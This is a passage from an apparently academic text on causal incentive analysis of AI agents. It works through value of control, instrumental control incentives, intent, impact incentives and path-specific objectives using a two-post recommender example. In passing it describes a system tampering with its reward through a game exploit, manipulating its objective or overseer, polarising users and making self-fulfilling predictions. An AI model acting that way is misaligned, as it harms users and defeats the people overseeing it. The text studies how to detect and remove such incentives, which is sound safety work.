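The chess example comes from Carey and colleagues, who used it and the pilot's broken altimeter to criticise the first attempt to turn the two values into predictions. In that attempt, published in 2019, Everitt and colleagues asked which parts of its environment a system "wants to influence". They defined an "intervention incentive" on a variable as a positive value of control, so the chess program has one on its opponent's resignation. Carey and colleagues objected that the definitions of the intervention incentive and the observation incentive both overstate incentives. The definition of the intervention incentive does so by including events the agent cannot bring about.

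They give another example, of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants her students to do well in a test. She would gain from controlling how many students attend and how many fall ill, so both variables have a positive value of control. Her decision affects attendance, since some students will stay at home if they can watch online, but it doesn't affect illness.

Everitt and colleagues partly anticipated this objection in their 2019 paper. They wrote that they wanted incentives to predict behaviour, and that an incentive to "control" a variable should therefore apply only if the variable is downstream of a decision. They chose the word "intervention" because it suggests a change made from outside the model. They compared valuing control over a variable that is not downstream of any decision to wishing that gravity were weaker. The two papers therefore agree about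 what the chess program can do, but disagree about whether the value of control it cannot exercise should count as an incentive.

Carey and colleagues reserved the word for cases in which the decision affects the variable and, through it, utility. Later work calls this an instrumental control incentive. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, makes the same distinction. Value of control concerns whether the agent would benefit from setting a variable, while an instrumental control incentive concerns what the agent is both interested in controlling and able to control.

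Taking away a system's influence can even raise the value of control. Everitt and colleagues discuss a question-answering system that is rewarded for correct answers. If people act on its predictions, it may earn the most by making a self-fulfilling one. Suppose investors ask whether a company will go bankrupt within a week, and the system earns 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The company will fail with probability 0.9 if investors read a prediction of bankruptcy, and with probability 0.3 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.4 for predicting survival and 0.8 for predicting bankruptcy, so the system predicts bankruptcy and makes it three times as likely. Direct control over the company's fate would raise the expected reward to 1, so the value of control is 0.2.

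In 2017 Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle. A biased coin decides what happens to each answer. On heads, people read the answer and the system earns nothing, whether it is right or wrong. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system earns its reward once the outcome is known. With the same probabilities as before, the arrangements compare as follows:

| What happens to the answer | Best answer | Can the answer affect the company? | Value of controlling the company's fate |
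|---|---|---|---|
| People read it and the system earns a reward | Bankruptcy | Yes | 0.2 |
| Nobody reads it and the system earns a reward | Survival | No | 0.6 |
| People read it and the system earns nothing | All equally good | Yes | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues explain that the oracle is safer because the system never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world. They had to check for ability separately, by looking for a path from the answer to the state of the world. Value of control alone would have ranked the unread answer as the least safe arrangement, although it is the only one in which the answer cannot affect the company. Its value of control is three times that of the original system because an unread prediction can no longer help bring about the outcome it predicts, so control over the state of the world would add more.

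### Control the system already has

A system that already influences a variable to its advantage has that benefit with or without a wizard, so the benefit cancels out of the value of control. In their Alignment Forum introduction, Everitt and colleagues raise this difficulty when they ask how to tell whether an agent wants to control a variable it can already influence. They note that imagining the agent has full control of the variable does not help, because that leads back to value of control.

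The two-post recommender shows how much can cancel. Each user prefers sport with probability q. The recommender gets 1 click for matching the user's taste and 0.5 for polarising her, which only a politics post does. Let O be whether the user is polarised. The value of controlling O follows from the definition and is a worked illustration, not a published result.

Without the wizard, the recommender expects q clicks from sport and 1.5 − q from politics. With him, it can have every user polarised whichever post it shows, so it should show the more popular topic and collect the extra 0.5 as well. No rule for polarisation can do better, because no post matches more users than the more popular topic does and polarisation never adds more than 0.5. The gain is therefore:

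VoC(O) = max(q, 1 − q) + 0.5 − max(q, 1.5 − q).

When q is below 0.75, the last term is 1.5 − q and the value is max(0, 2q − 1). When q is 0.75 or more, the last term is q and the value is 0.5.

| q | Optimal post | Clicks without the wizard | Clicks with the wizard | Value of controlling O | Users polarised without the wizard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Politics | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | All |
| 0.5 | Politics | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | All |
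| 0.6 | Politics | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | All |
| 0.8 | Sport | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | None |

The recommender polarises everyone in the first three rows, where the value is low or zero, and no one in the last row, where it is highest. It can polarise users only by showing them politics. At q = 0.8, switching to politics would gain 0.5 clicks from polarisation but lose 0.6 from showing most users a topic they don't like.

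Controlling O can have zero value even when the bonus for polarisation alone determines which post the recommender shows. At q = 0.5, the two posts would tie without the bonus, but with it only politics is optimal, so every user ends up polarised. At q = 0.4, the zero might seem harmless because most users prefer politics and the recommender would show it to them even without the bonus.

Restricting the prediction to variables the agent can affect does not make it reliable either. Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2019 that if a variable is downstream of the decision and has an intervention incentive, the agent may use its decision to control it as an instrumental goal, meaning a goal pursued for the sake of something else. O is downstream of the decision in every row. At q = 0.8, O has an intervention incentive and the recommender leaves users unpolarised, but at q = 0.5, O has no such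 incentive and the recommender polarises them all.

A value of exactly zero depends on politics posts polarising users without fail. Suppose instead that a politics post polarises a user with probability r, and keep q at 0.4. Politics is then worth 0.6 + 0.5r, which is always more than the 0.4 from sport, so the recommender shows politics and polarises a share r of its users. The wizard can still bring the total to 1.1, so controlling O is worth

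1.1 − (0.6 + 0.5r) = 0.5 × (1 − r).

If politics posts never polarise anyone, the value of control is 0.5. If they polarise half the users, it is 0.25, and if they polarise 99 in 100, it is 0.005. The value here falls steadily as the recommender's actual influence grows, so an auditor who looked only at variables whose value of control was above some threshold would miss the recommender that polarises the most users.

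In the extreme case, a recommender's reward does not depend on its users' tastes. It gets 0.5 clicks from each user who is polarised and none from the others. It shows everyone politics, which polarises them all, and gets 0.5 clicks from each. Being able to set polarisation directly would not increase its clicks, so the value of control over polarisation is zero, even though the recommender is rewarded only when users are polarised.

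### Wanting less of what it causes

A positive value of control does not show which way the agent would like the variable to move. Suppose the designers replace the bonus for polarisation in the recommender's utility with a penalty of 0.05 for each polarised user. At q = 0.4, a sport post has an expected utility of 0.4. A politics post matches the tastes of 60 per cent of users but polarises all users, so its expected utility is 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. Because this is higher than 0.4, the recommender still shows politics and polarises everyone.

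The wizard's best rule is now that politics posts polarise no one. This raises the expected utility to 0.6, so controlling O is worth 0.05. The original recommender also polarises everyone and has a positive value of control at q = 0.6, but there control is valuable because it allows the recommender to polarise users without showing them politics. From the two positive values alone, an analyst could not tell which recommender seeks polarisation and which only tolerates it.

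A larger penalty can stop the polarisation while raising the value of controlling O. At q = 0.4, the recommender shows politics as long as the penalty is below 0.2, and the value of controlling O equals the penalty, because the wizard could remove the penalty by making politics posts harmless. Above 0.2, the recommender switches to sport and polarises no one. Its expected utility is then 0.4, and the wizard could still raise it to 0.6 by making politics posts harmless, so the value of control stays at 0.2. Raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.3 therefore stops the polarisation but quadruples the value of controlling O, from 0.05 to 0.2.

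The analyst can recover the direction by forcing O to each of its values and comparing the best expected utilities. With the 0.05 penalty, these are 0.6 when no user is polarised and 0.55 when all are. With the original bonus, they are 0.6 and 1.1. The comparison shows which value the recommender prefers, but not which it brings about. With the small penalty, the recommender polarises users even though it prefers them unpolarised.

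### Control that only improves a signal

Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper uses the same example throughout: a system that recommends a calorie intake and has the user's fitness as its utility. The system cannot observe how active she is, so it relies on the step count from her fitness tracker. Arrows run from her physical activity to the step count and her fitness. The tracker's firmware also affects the count, and an information link runs from the count to the recommendation.

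Activity, firmware and step count can all have a positive value of control, for different reasons. Making the user more active would make her fitter, while making the count more accurate would help the system recommend the right diet. Everitt and colleagues call the incentive to change activity a direct intervention incentive, because a path of arrows leads from activity to fitness without passing through the decision. The incentive to change the step count is indirect, or an incentive for information, because the count can affect fitness only by changing the recommendation. They note that a variable can have both kinds of incentive.

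Some numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose half the users are active, and the tracker classifies a user as active or inactive correctly 80 per cent of the time, whichever she is. Fitness is 1 if the diet suits the user's activity and 0 if it does not, plus 1 more if she is active. A system that follows the tracker expects 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The wizard's options compare as follows:

| What the wizard does | Expected fitness | Change |
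|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 | – |
| Makes every user active | 2.0 | +0.7 |
| Makes the step count always accurate | 1.5 | +0.2 |
| Makes the step count read "active" for everyone | 1.0 | −0.3 |

Controlling the step count is worth 0.2, but a high count is not in itself useful to the system. If the system inflated everyone's steps, it would still have to guess, so the value of do, which only considers forcing the count to a single value, is zero.

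An app whose reward is the recorded count, 1 for each user the tracker marks as active, also has a positive value of control for that count, equal to 0.5 per user if half the readings are "active". The app would gain from a tracker that counted a shaken wrist as a long walk, but such a tracker would harm the diet system. Designers would therefore need to protect the count from the app, while the diet system would share their incentive to keep it accurate.

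A zero value of do is a useful sign that an agent wants only information from a variable, but it misses some cases. Forcing the firmware to its most accurate version also raises expected fitness by 0.2, so the firmware has a positive value of do, although it too matters only because it makes the count more informative. An analyst has to look at the paths to identify why the value is positive.

Everitt and colleagues add one more variable, the tracker's designer. If the system already knows exactly which firmware the tracker runs, information about the designer is of no use to it. But the system would have gained if she had been better at her job, because she might have produced a better tracker. Controlling her ability is therefore valuable, though it is one step further removed from the recommendation.

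The diet system cannot influence any of these things. In a diagram with a single decision, a variable that matters only for the information it provides must lie upstream of that decision, and a decision cannot affect what comes before it. The system could influence such a variable only if it had an earlier decision. If it could first install new firmware that made the count always accurate, and doing so reduced its utility by less than 0.2, every optimal policy would install it. The system would then influence the firmware and the step count, but not the user's activity.

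### What the value of control can rule out

In the Alignment Forum introduction, Everitt and colleagues defend the value of control as a measure of what an agent would like to influence if it could. Mr Jones, who has a lawn to water, would gain from controlling the weather, although his sprinkler has no effect on it. He would not gain from controlling whether his newspaper arrives, because that doesn't affect the grass. On this view, the variables with value of control include some that the agent cannot influence, but leave out any that it has no use for influencing.

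The limit matters because real diagrams may leave out some of an agent's powers. Everitt and colleagues mention a 2014 demonstration in which a sequence of actions made the game *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code. A diagram drawn from the game's rules would have no arrow from the player's actions to the program that keeps score. An agent trained to play for reward could in principle use such a flaw to give itself a high reward without finishing the game. The value of controlling the reward would have been positive in the original diagram, even before anyone knew about the flaw. Everitt and colleagues suggest using results like this to find the points of influence that need extra protection.

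The defence holds for the graphical test when the diagram has only one decision. The agent can gain by influencing a variable X only if X lies on a directed path from the decision to utility. The part of the path from X to utility cannot return to the decision, because the diagram has no loops. It therefore contains no information links, since these all end at the decision. The minimal reduction deletes only information links, so this part of the path survives and X passes the test for value of control. Every variable through which the agent could affect its utility therefore passes the test. Some others also pass, such as the weather, the opponent's resignation and race in the grade predictor.

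If X fails the test, the agent cannot raise or lower its utility through X, whatever the numbers are. It may still change X as a side effect of pursuing something else. For example, the question-answering system may still bankrupt a company when its answers receive no reward.

The value calculated for a particular model does not provide such a limit. A designer who used the calculation instead of the graphical test, hoping for a more precise answer, would remove O from the list whenever q is 0.5 or less, even though the recommender polarises everyone in those cases.

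Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graphical test can err in the opposite direction and overestimate incentives, because some choices of numbers that fit a diagram create none. They expect such exceptions to be rare. In 1995 Christopher Meek proved a result of this kind for d-separation, showing that d-connected variables are dependent under almost all choices of probabilities. Even if a similar result held for value of control, it would guarantee only that the value is above zero, and the value can be as small as the 0.005 clicks in the case where politics posts polarise 99 users in 100.

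Value of control does limit how much an agent could gain from new powers. At q = 0.4, the value of controlling O is zero, and the original recommender would indeed gain nothing from another way to polarise its users, such as inflammatory notifications, because its posts already polarise them all. This holds only while the posts have that effect. If the designers found a way to stop politics posts from polarising anyone, the recommender would no longer polarise its users, but the value of controlling O would rise from zero to 0.5 clicks, and the recommender would now have a use for the notifications.

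## Instrumental control, intent and side effects

The value of control leaves out what the recommender already gains by polarising its users. To measure that gain, an analyst has to remove its influence on them and keep everything else the same.

### One effect at a time

Switching posts changes both how well the recommender matches the user's taste and whether she ends up polarised, so comparing the two posts cannot separate these effects. Carey and colleagues address the same problem in their lecturer example, where putting a lecture online affects test scores both directly and by lowering attendance. To isolate the effect of attendance, they consider the scores students would get if the lecture stayed offline but attendance fell as if it were online. The lecturer cannot bring about this combination, but a causal model still determines the resulting scores.

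For the recommender at q = 0.6, the calculation has four steps:

1. Start from the optimal policy. It shows politics, so O = 1, and it expects 0.9 clicks.
2. Work out what O would have been if the recommender had shown sport. The answer is 0.
3. Go back to the politics post, keep the user's taste as it was, and force O to 0. The user now gives 1 click if she prefers politics and none if she prefers sport.
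4. Average over the two tastes. The result is 0.4 clicks, half a click less than before.

Everitt and colleagues write the clicks in the third step as a nested counterfactual, which is one hypothetical inside another. For a decision d and background terms ε,

U_{O_d}(ε) = U_o(ε), where o = O_d(ε).

O_d(ε) is the value O would take under decision d. U_o(ε) is the number of clicks when we set O to that value and leave the actual post unchanged.

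### A route from the decision to utility

There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

E[U_{X_d} | z] ≠ E[U | z],

where z is something the agent may observe before it chooses. The two-post recommender observes nothing, so z drops out and the comparison is between two plain averages:

| q | Optimal post | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with the other post's effect on O | Instrumental control incentive on O? |
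|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Politics | 1.1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.5 | Politics | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.6 | Politics | 0.9 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 0.8 | Sport | 0.8 | 1.3 | Yes |

The user's taste, T, has no such incentive at any q. No arrow runs from the decision to T, so T_d always equals T, and replacing one with the other changes nothing. Yet control over T would be worth 0.6 clicks at q = 0.6, three times as much as control over O.

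The difference between the two averages is a natural indirect effect, Judea Pearl's 2001 term for the part of a decision's effect on an outcome that passes through a particular variable. At q = 0.6, switching from politics to sport loses 0.3 clicks overall. The recommender gains 0.2 by matching more users but loses 0.5 because it no longer polarises any.

These two parts can cancel out. At q = 0.75, switching from politics to sport gains half a click from better matching and loses half a click from polarisation, so the expected number of clicks is the same for both posts. The recommender therefore has no instrumental control incentive on clicks, although it still has one on O.

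An analyst who has only the diagram can test for the incentive by looking for a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. Everitt and colleagues prove that this test is sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. The decision cannot change X without a directed path from the decision to X, and changing X cannot change utility without a directed path from X to utility. If the full path exists, having each node on it copy the value of the node before it, as in the proof for value of control, makes the decision affect utility through X.

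In the content recommender example, the path test picks out the user's influenced opinions and her clicks. It excludes her original opinions and the system's model of them, although both admit value of control. In the grade predictor, it excludes race, high school, education and grade, because the predicted grade affects only accuracy. In the lecture example, it picks out attendance and test scores but not student illness.

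A long-standing worry about advanced AI, suggested by Stuart Russell, is that a system would try to manipulate its objective function, or the person overseeing it, to get more reward. Everitt and colleagues describe such a system as having an instrumental control incentive on its objective function or on the overseer's behaviour.

The incentive does not predict what the system will do. At q = 0.8 the recommender shows sport and polarises no one, but the incentive on O is still present, because a sport post would get 1.3 clicks instead of 0.8 if it had the politics post's effect on polarisation. The effect through O is half a click at every q, so its size does not indicate which recommenders polarise their users either.

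The definition also does not require the agent's effect on the variable to increase its utility. With the earlier penalty of 0.05 for each polarised user, the recommender at q = 0.4 shows politics for an expected utility of 0.55. If it still showed politics but O took the value it would have under the sport post, expected utility would rise to 0.6. Because these values differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on O, even though polarising users lowers the recommender's utility. To distinguish this from a case where the effect on O raises utility, an analyst has to check the sign of the difference.

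When a system makes several decisions, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at the others. Carey gives the example of a lock with two dials and the combination 9, 9. If the agent sets the first dial to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the position of the second. If it sets the first dial to 8, it has no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever it does next. He therefore distinguishes incentives that exist whatever the agent does at its other decisions from those that exist only if it acts optimally at them. The single-decision path test can still rule out all of these incentives if the analyst treats the other decisions as uncertain variables.

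### Whether the effect was the reason

The recommender shows politics at both q = 0.4 and q = 0.6. If polarisation earned no clicks, it would switch to sport at q = 0.6 but still show politics at q = 0.4. Definitions of intent are meant to capture this difference by making intent depend on whether an effect was part of the reason for the choice.

In 2015 Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed finding an agent's intentions by deleting nodes from an influence diagram and checking which deletions affect its choice. Everitt and colleagues consider this more refined than their own incentive concept, because it picks out only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does. However, they do not think the definition is properly formalised, and they doubt that it applies to every diagram. In 2018 Joseph Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defined intention using structural causal models, a definition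 that Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues revised in *The Reasons that Agents Act*.

Under the basic test in that paper, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been certain to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

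For the recommender, the other action is showing sport and the outcome is a polarised user. If sport posts were guaranteed to polarise too, a sport post would expect q + 0.5 clicks:

| q | Politics post | Sport post with polarisation guaranteed | Does the recommender intend to polarise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | No |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes, by a tie |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Yes |

At q = 0.8 the recommender shows sport, but it does not intend to leave users unpolarised. Even a politics post guaranteed not to polarise them would get only 0.2 expected clicks, against 0.8 for sport.

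The tie at q = 0.5 matters because a loosely worded test gives no clear answer there. If we ask whether the recommender would still choose politics if polarisation were guaranteed, the reply is that it might, since the two posts would be equally good. Deleting O from the diagram also leaves the posts level, so the 2015 proposal would need an extra rule to settle the case. Ward and colleagues require only that the other action become "just as good", which sport does. Carey's formal version has two conditions, for an actual policy π*, an alternative π′ and a set of variables Z:

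- π′ has a lower expected utility than π*.
- If the variables in Z took the values they have under π*, π′ would do at least as well as π* actually does.

In symbols, the second condition is E_π′[U_{Z_π*}] ≥ E_π*[U]. At q = 0.5, sport initially gets 0.5 clicks and politics gets 1.0, which meets the first condition. Guaranteeing polarisation raises sport to exactly 1.0, which meets the second, so the recommender intends to polarise. At q = 0.75, the two posts are equally good from the start. The first condition excludes this tie, so a recommender that shows politics does not intend any outcome, including clicks, by choosing it over sport.

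Carey presents his version as equivalent to the 2018 and 2024 definitions, but Ward and colleagues report at least one difference between those two. An agent can intend an outcome under the 2018 definition even if it does not believe it can influence that outcome.

An agent can act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and that she would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Even if she were guaranteed the tax deduction without giving, keeping the money would still be worse than donating it. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes to be intended together, provided that no smaller set would be enough, which excludes the charity's newsletter that Alice also receives.

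Because of this refinement, what the recommender intends at q = 0.4 depends on how much detail the diagram contains. Suppose the analyst adds a node for whether the post matches the user's taste. If sport posts had the politics post's matches but did not polarise, their expected clicks would be 0.6. If they polarised but kept their own matches, the figure would be 0.9. With both effects it would be 1.1, the same as for the politics post. Neither effect is enough alone, so together they form a smallest set, and by this definition the recommender intends both to match and to polarise. Without the extra node, the only smallest set consists of clicks, even though the recommender is the same.

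Ward and colleagues also ask in which circumstances the agent intended the outcome. For example, a spy sends signals to lead submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine chooses the minefield at random, the spy wanted that result but did not intentionally cause it. They therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes and circumstances such that guaranteeing those outcomes in those circumstances would make the other action just as good. At q = 0.6, guaranteeing polarisation for sport fans alone would raise the sport post from 0.6 to 0.9 clicks, the same as the politics post. So the recommender intends to polarise the sport fans but not the politics fans. At q = 0.55, guaranteeing polarisation for only one group is not enough, so the recommender intends to polarise both.

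Intent also depends on what the agent believes. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis plans to kill his uncle. Driving to his uncle's house, he gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle. Ward and colleagues therefore draw the diagram from the agent's beliefs when they ask what it intended, whereas an analyst looking for an instrumental control incentive draws it from the facts.

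Carey also defines a second kind of intent. He takes the effect away from the actual policy and asks whether that policy would then do as badly as the alternative. He calls this kind subtractive, and the first kind, in which he gives the effect to the alternative, additive. In the two-post recommender, the two kinds always agree because polarisation is worth the same half click with either post.

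The additive and subtractive tests for intent can disagree when an effect is useful only in combination with the agent's actual choice. Suppose polarised users click more on politics posts but not on sport posts. At q = 0.6, the recommender shows politics, for 0.9 expected clicks. If polarisation were guaranteed, the sport post would still get only 0.6, less than the 0.9 from politics, so the recommender has no additive intent to polarise. Without polarisation, the politics post would fall to 0.4, below the 0.6 from sport, so it does have subtractive intent. The additive test therefore fails to detect that the recommender shows politics only because it polarises.

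Both kinds of intent have the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive, a directed path from the decision through the variable to utility. The definitions give different results only once the diagram has numbers. For example, with the 0.05 penalty at q = 0.4, there is an instrumental control incentive on O, but guaranteed polarisation would only make the sport post worse, so the recommender has no intent to polarise.

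### Lost sleep

Some effects of a decision contribute nothing to utility. Suppose that users lose sleep exactly when they see a politics post. A new variable S in the diagram represents this effect and is 1 if the user loses sleep. S has an arrow from D and no outgoing arrows.

Control over S has no value, and there is no instrumental control incentive on S, because no path runs from S to clicks. The recommender does not intend the lost sleep either, because a sport post guaranteed to keep users awake would get no more clicks than an ordinary one. Yet whenever q is below 0.75, the only optimal policy keeps every user awake.

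Ward and colleagues give a similar example. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He knew this would happen but did not intend it. They note that the law distinguishes direct intent, which requires wanting the outcome, from indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what the person wanted. Their definition captures only direct intent. If indirect intent applied to the recommender, it would cover the lost sleep.

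Carey introduces the impact incentive to cover side effects as well as means. It compares optimal behaviour with a baseline policy π′, which the analyst chooses along with a measure of distance δ and a threshold c above zero. There is an impact incentive on a variable W if, for every optimal policy π,

E[δ(W^π(ε), W^π′(ε))] > c, for at least one setting ε of the background terms.

W^π(ε) is the value of W when the agent follows π. As printed, his definition allows only variables that are not downstream of the decision. This looks like a slip, since a decision cannot affect such variables and his theorem about the incentive requires them to be downstream.

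Suppose the baseline policy shows everyone sport, the distance is the absolute difference, and c is 0.5. At q = 0.6 the optimal policy raises S from 0 to 1, so there is an impact incentive on S. There is also one on O for the same reason, and one on clicks because a politics fan gives 1.5 clicks instead of none. There is none on T. At q = 0.8 the optimal policy is the baseline, so there is no impact incentive on any variable.

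The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is a policy that shows everyone politics, the recommender has no impact incentive on sleep at q = 0.6, although it keeps all its users awake. It does have one at q = 0.8, because there it lets them sleep. A baseline is useful only if it leads to an outcome the designers would accept.

A diagram admits an impact incentive on W if W and at least one utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if they are on different paths. A utility node must be downstream because otherwise every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal policy need not have any impact. For example, the question-answering system that earns nothing for answers people read has no impact incentive, though its answers can still bankrupt a company.

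Carey describes impact incentives as the more inclusive concept, and any diagram that admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable also admits an impact incentive on it. With particular numbers, though, a variable can have an instrumental control incentive without an impact incentive. At q = 0.75, the two posts tie and every policy is optimal. Any baseline the analyst picks is therefore optimal, so there is no impact incentive on O, but there is still an instrumental control incentive on it.

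Whether an effect counts as a means or a side effect can also depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the agent. Carey illustrates this with an example about Q-learning, which he credits to Paul Christiano. Q-learning trains a program to estimate the reward each action will bring and take the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst treats the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, the state of the world after its action lies on the path to reward and admits an instrumental control incentive. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, the path runs directly from the action to the estimate, and the later state becomes a side effect. The program behaves the same way in both cases, and any harm it does may be just as closely fitted to its reward.

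### Rewarding clicks from an unchanged user

A designer can keep the recommender but remove its instrumental control incentive on polarisation by breaking the path from O to utility. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but these changes no longer affect the reward. The system keeps an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it still has a reason to show posts the user likes.

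In the two-post example, the new reward is the number of clicks from a user who stays unpolarised. Its expected value is q for a sport post and 1 − q for a politics post. At q = 0.6 the recommender switches to sport and polarises no one, although its actual clicks fall from 0.9 to 0.6. At q = 0.4 it still shows politics, which polarises every user and makes them lose a night's sleep. The redesign changes the choice of post only when q is between 0.5 and 0.75, where the extra clicks from polarisation had made politics the better choice. At q = 0.5, the two posts have the same expected reward under the redesign.

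The same thing happens in longer interactions. A commenter on the Alignment Forum describes a system that plans a series of five links. A user follows a link about cats half the time and a first link about pandas 40 per cent of the time, but once she has read about pandas she follows every further panda link. Assuming she leaves as soon as she declines a link, five cat links get about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda links get 2. A system that ignores the change in her opinion calculates an average of 0.66 clicks for the panda links and chooses cats. But the commenter adds that if every available post changes the user's opinions, her opinions will change whichever posts the system chooses.

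The redesign also needs a model of how a user would have clicked if earlier posts had not changed her, which nobody observes. Everitt and colleagues warn that the prediction must not include the effect of those posts, and suggest training the model on posts that users see individually. The commenter replies that using one post per user would work but would leave much less data and perhaps a much worse recommender. Carey points to 2022 work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who give assumptions under which an analyst can infer the unobserved clicks from gradual shifts in behaviour over long interactions.

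Even with plenty of data, it may be unclear what the model should predict. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post by Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, gives the example of a game company that wants new players to buy expensive weapons. A player knows at first that a sword and a flashy mace are equally good. If the company matches him against a strong opponent with a mace, he both comes to overrate maces and starts learning to use one. He then buys the mace. If his opponent has a sword, his opinion stays accurate, he learns to use a sword, and he buys the cheaper sword.

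To remove the incentive to mislead the player, the designers reward the system for what he would have bought if he had kept his original opinion. After a match against a mace, the system must therefore predict what a player would buy if he had learned to use a mace but did not overrate it. It has no data on such players. The redesign works if the system has learned that purchases follow opinions, because it then predicts a sword. But it may instead have learned that purchases follow skills, which fits its data equally well. It would then predict a mace and keep arranging the misleading matches.

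The two-post recommender has the same problem in an extreme form. Politics posts always polarise and sport posts never do, so the training data contain no unpolarised users looking at a politics post. The extra half click could come from polarisation or from the politics post itself, and a model trained on these data cannot separate the two effects. If it learns that the extra half click comes from the post, it predicts 0.9 clicks for politics at q = 0.6, and the recommender polarises everyone as before.

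In reply to Gorman, the researchers who introduced the incentive agreed that a system without it can still influence the variable. They had by then renamed the "control incentive" the "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than this suggests, because a system without the incentive can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

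### Objectives that ignore a path

The predicted-click reward belongs to a wider class that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues named path-specific objectives in 2022. The designer identifies a delicate variable that the system should not try to influence, and trains the system on an objective that leaves out any effect passing through it. For the recommender, this means choosing the post d that maximises

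E[U_{O_b}], with the post set to d,

where b is a baseline post and O_b is the polarisation that b would cause. With sport as the baseline, O_b is always 0. Carey describes the system's task as choosing while imagining that it cannot influence the delicate variable. He includes Armstrong's remedy for self-fulfilling predictions in the same class.

The choice of baseline can matter. If polarisation adds half a click to either post, holding O at 0 or at 1 makes no difference. But if polarised users click more only on politics posts, then at q = 0.6, holding O at 1 gives politics 0.9 clicks and sport 0.6, so the recommender shows politics and polarises everyone, whereas holding O at 0 makes it show sport.

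A path-specific objective also gives the system no reason to protect the variable it ignores. Suppose the designers add a calm politics post that polarises no one but gets 0.98 clicks from each politics fan instead of 1. At q = 0.4, the calm post has 0.588 expected clicks, while the ordinary politics post has 0.6 when its effect on polarisation is left out. The recommender therefore chooses the ordinary post, which polarises every user, to gain 0.012 expected clicks. Carey argues that such an objective works only if the delicate variable is robust to unintentional influence, and he regards it as an open question when that will be true.

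The alternative is an impact measure, which penalises the system for moving a variable away from its baseline value. If the recommender loses λ for each user who loses sleep, recommending politics at q = 0.6 has an expected utility of 0.9 − λ, and the recommender switches to sport once λ exceeds 0.3. The penalty works by creating a path from S to utility, which introduces an instrumental control incentive on S that was absent before. Carey notes that impact measures generally have this consequence.

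He recommends path-specific objectives when designers are worried about deliberate manipulation. These objectives leave users free to discover new interests, which designers may welcome. An impact measure suits cases where designers know what value the variable should have and want to keep it there regardless of what is changing it. For instance, if politically motivated content creators are drawing users into extremism, designers may want the recommender to suppress that content. A recommender trained to ignore users' opinions would have no incentive to do so. An impact measure can also avoid the problem of unobservable clicks if it compares a variable's distribution across users under the two policies, since designers can measure both distributions by experiment.

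The table applies all the concepts to the recommender at q = 0.6, assuming there is no click history and using "show everyone sport" as the baseline for impact. The value of information is not defined for variables downstream of the decision. At q = 0.8, there would still be an instrumental control incentive on O, but no intent to influence O and no impact incentive on it.

| Concept | Taste (T) | Polarisation (O) | Lost sleep (S) | Clicks (U) |
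|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 0.3 | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| Value of control | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Response incentive | No | No | No | No |
| Instrumental control incentive | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intent, in choosing politics over sport | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Impact incentive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

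## Whether trained systems act on an incentive

At q = 0.6, where politics is the optimal post, a recommender that a company has actually trained may still show sport and polarise no one. An incentive in a diagram describes optimal policies in a model. Four further things must hold before it appears as behaviour:

1. The diagram and its numbers match the environment. The two-post model assumes that politics posts always polarise. If they polarise only 30 per cent of users, a politics post expects 0.55 clicks, fewer than the 0.6 from sport.
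2. The utility node contains what training rewarded. If the training data leave out the extra clicks from polarised users, politics earns only 0.4 in training.
3. Training finds a policy close to optimal. A recommender that starts with sport and never tries politics cannot learn that politics gets more clicks.
4. The system can carry out the policy. A recommender that cannot tell the two kinds of post apart will show a mixture, whichever kind would earn more.

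Even when all four hold, someone still has to judge whether the behaviour is harmful. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) compares a news recommender with a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. Both change the people whose behaviour they predict. The designers want the warnings to make drivers brake and so prevent the predicted crashes, but they do not want the recommender to make readers more predictable by changing their interests. In both cases a path can run from the decision through people's behaviour to utility, and no incentive concept distinguishes the good path from the bad one.

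The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and that causal diagrams are poorly suited to expressing relationships that change over time. Both limits matter for a real recommender, which may have several conflicting incentives and users whose interests shift with every post.

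### Incentives that the training method hides

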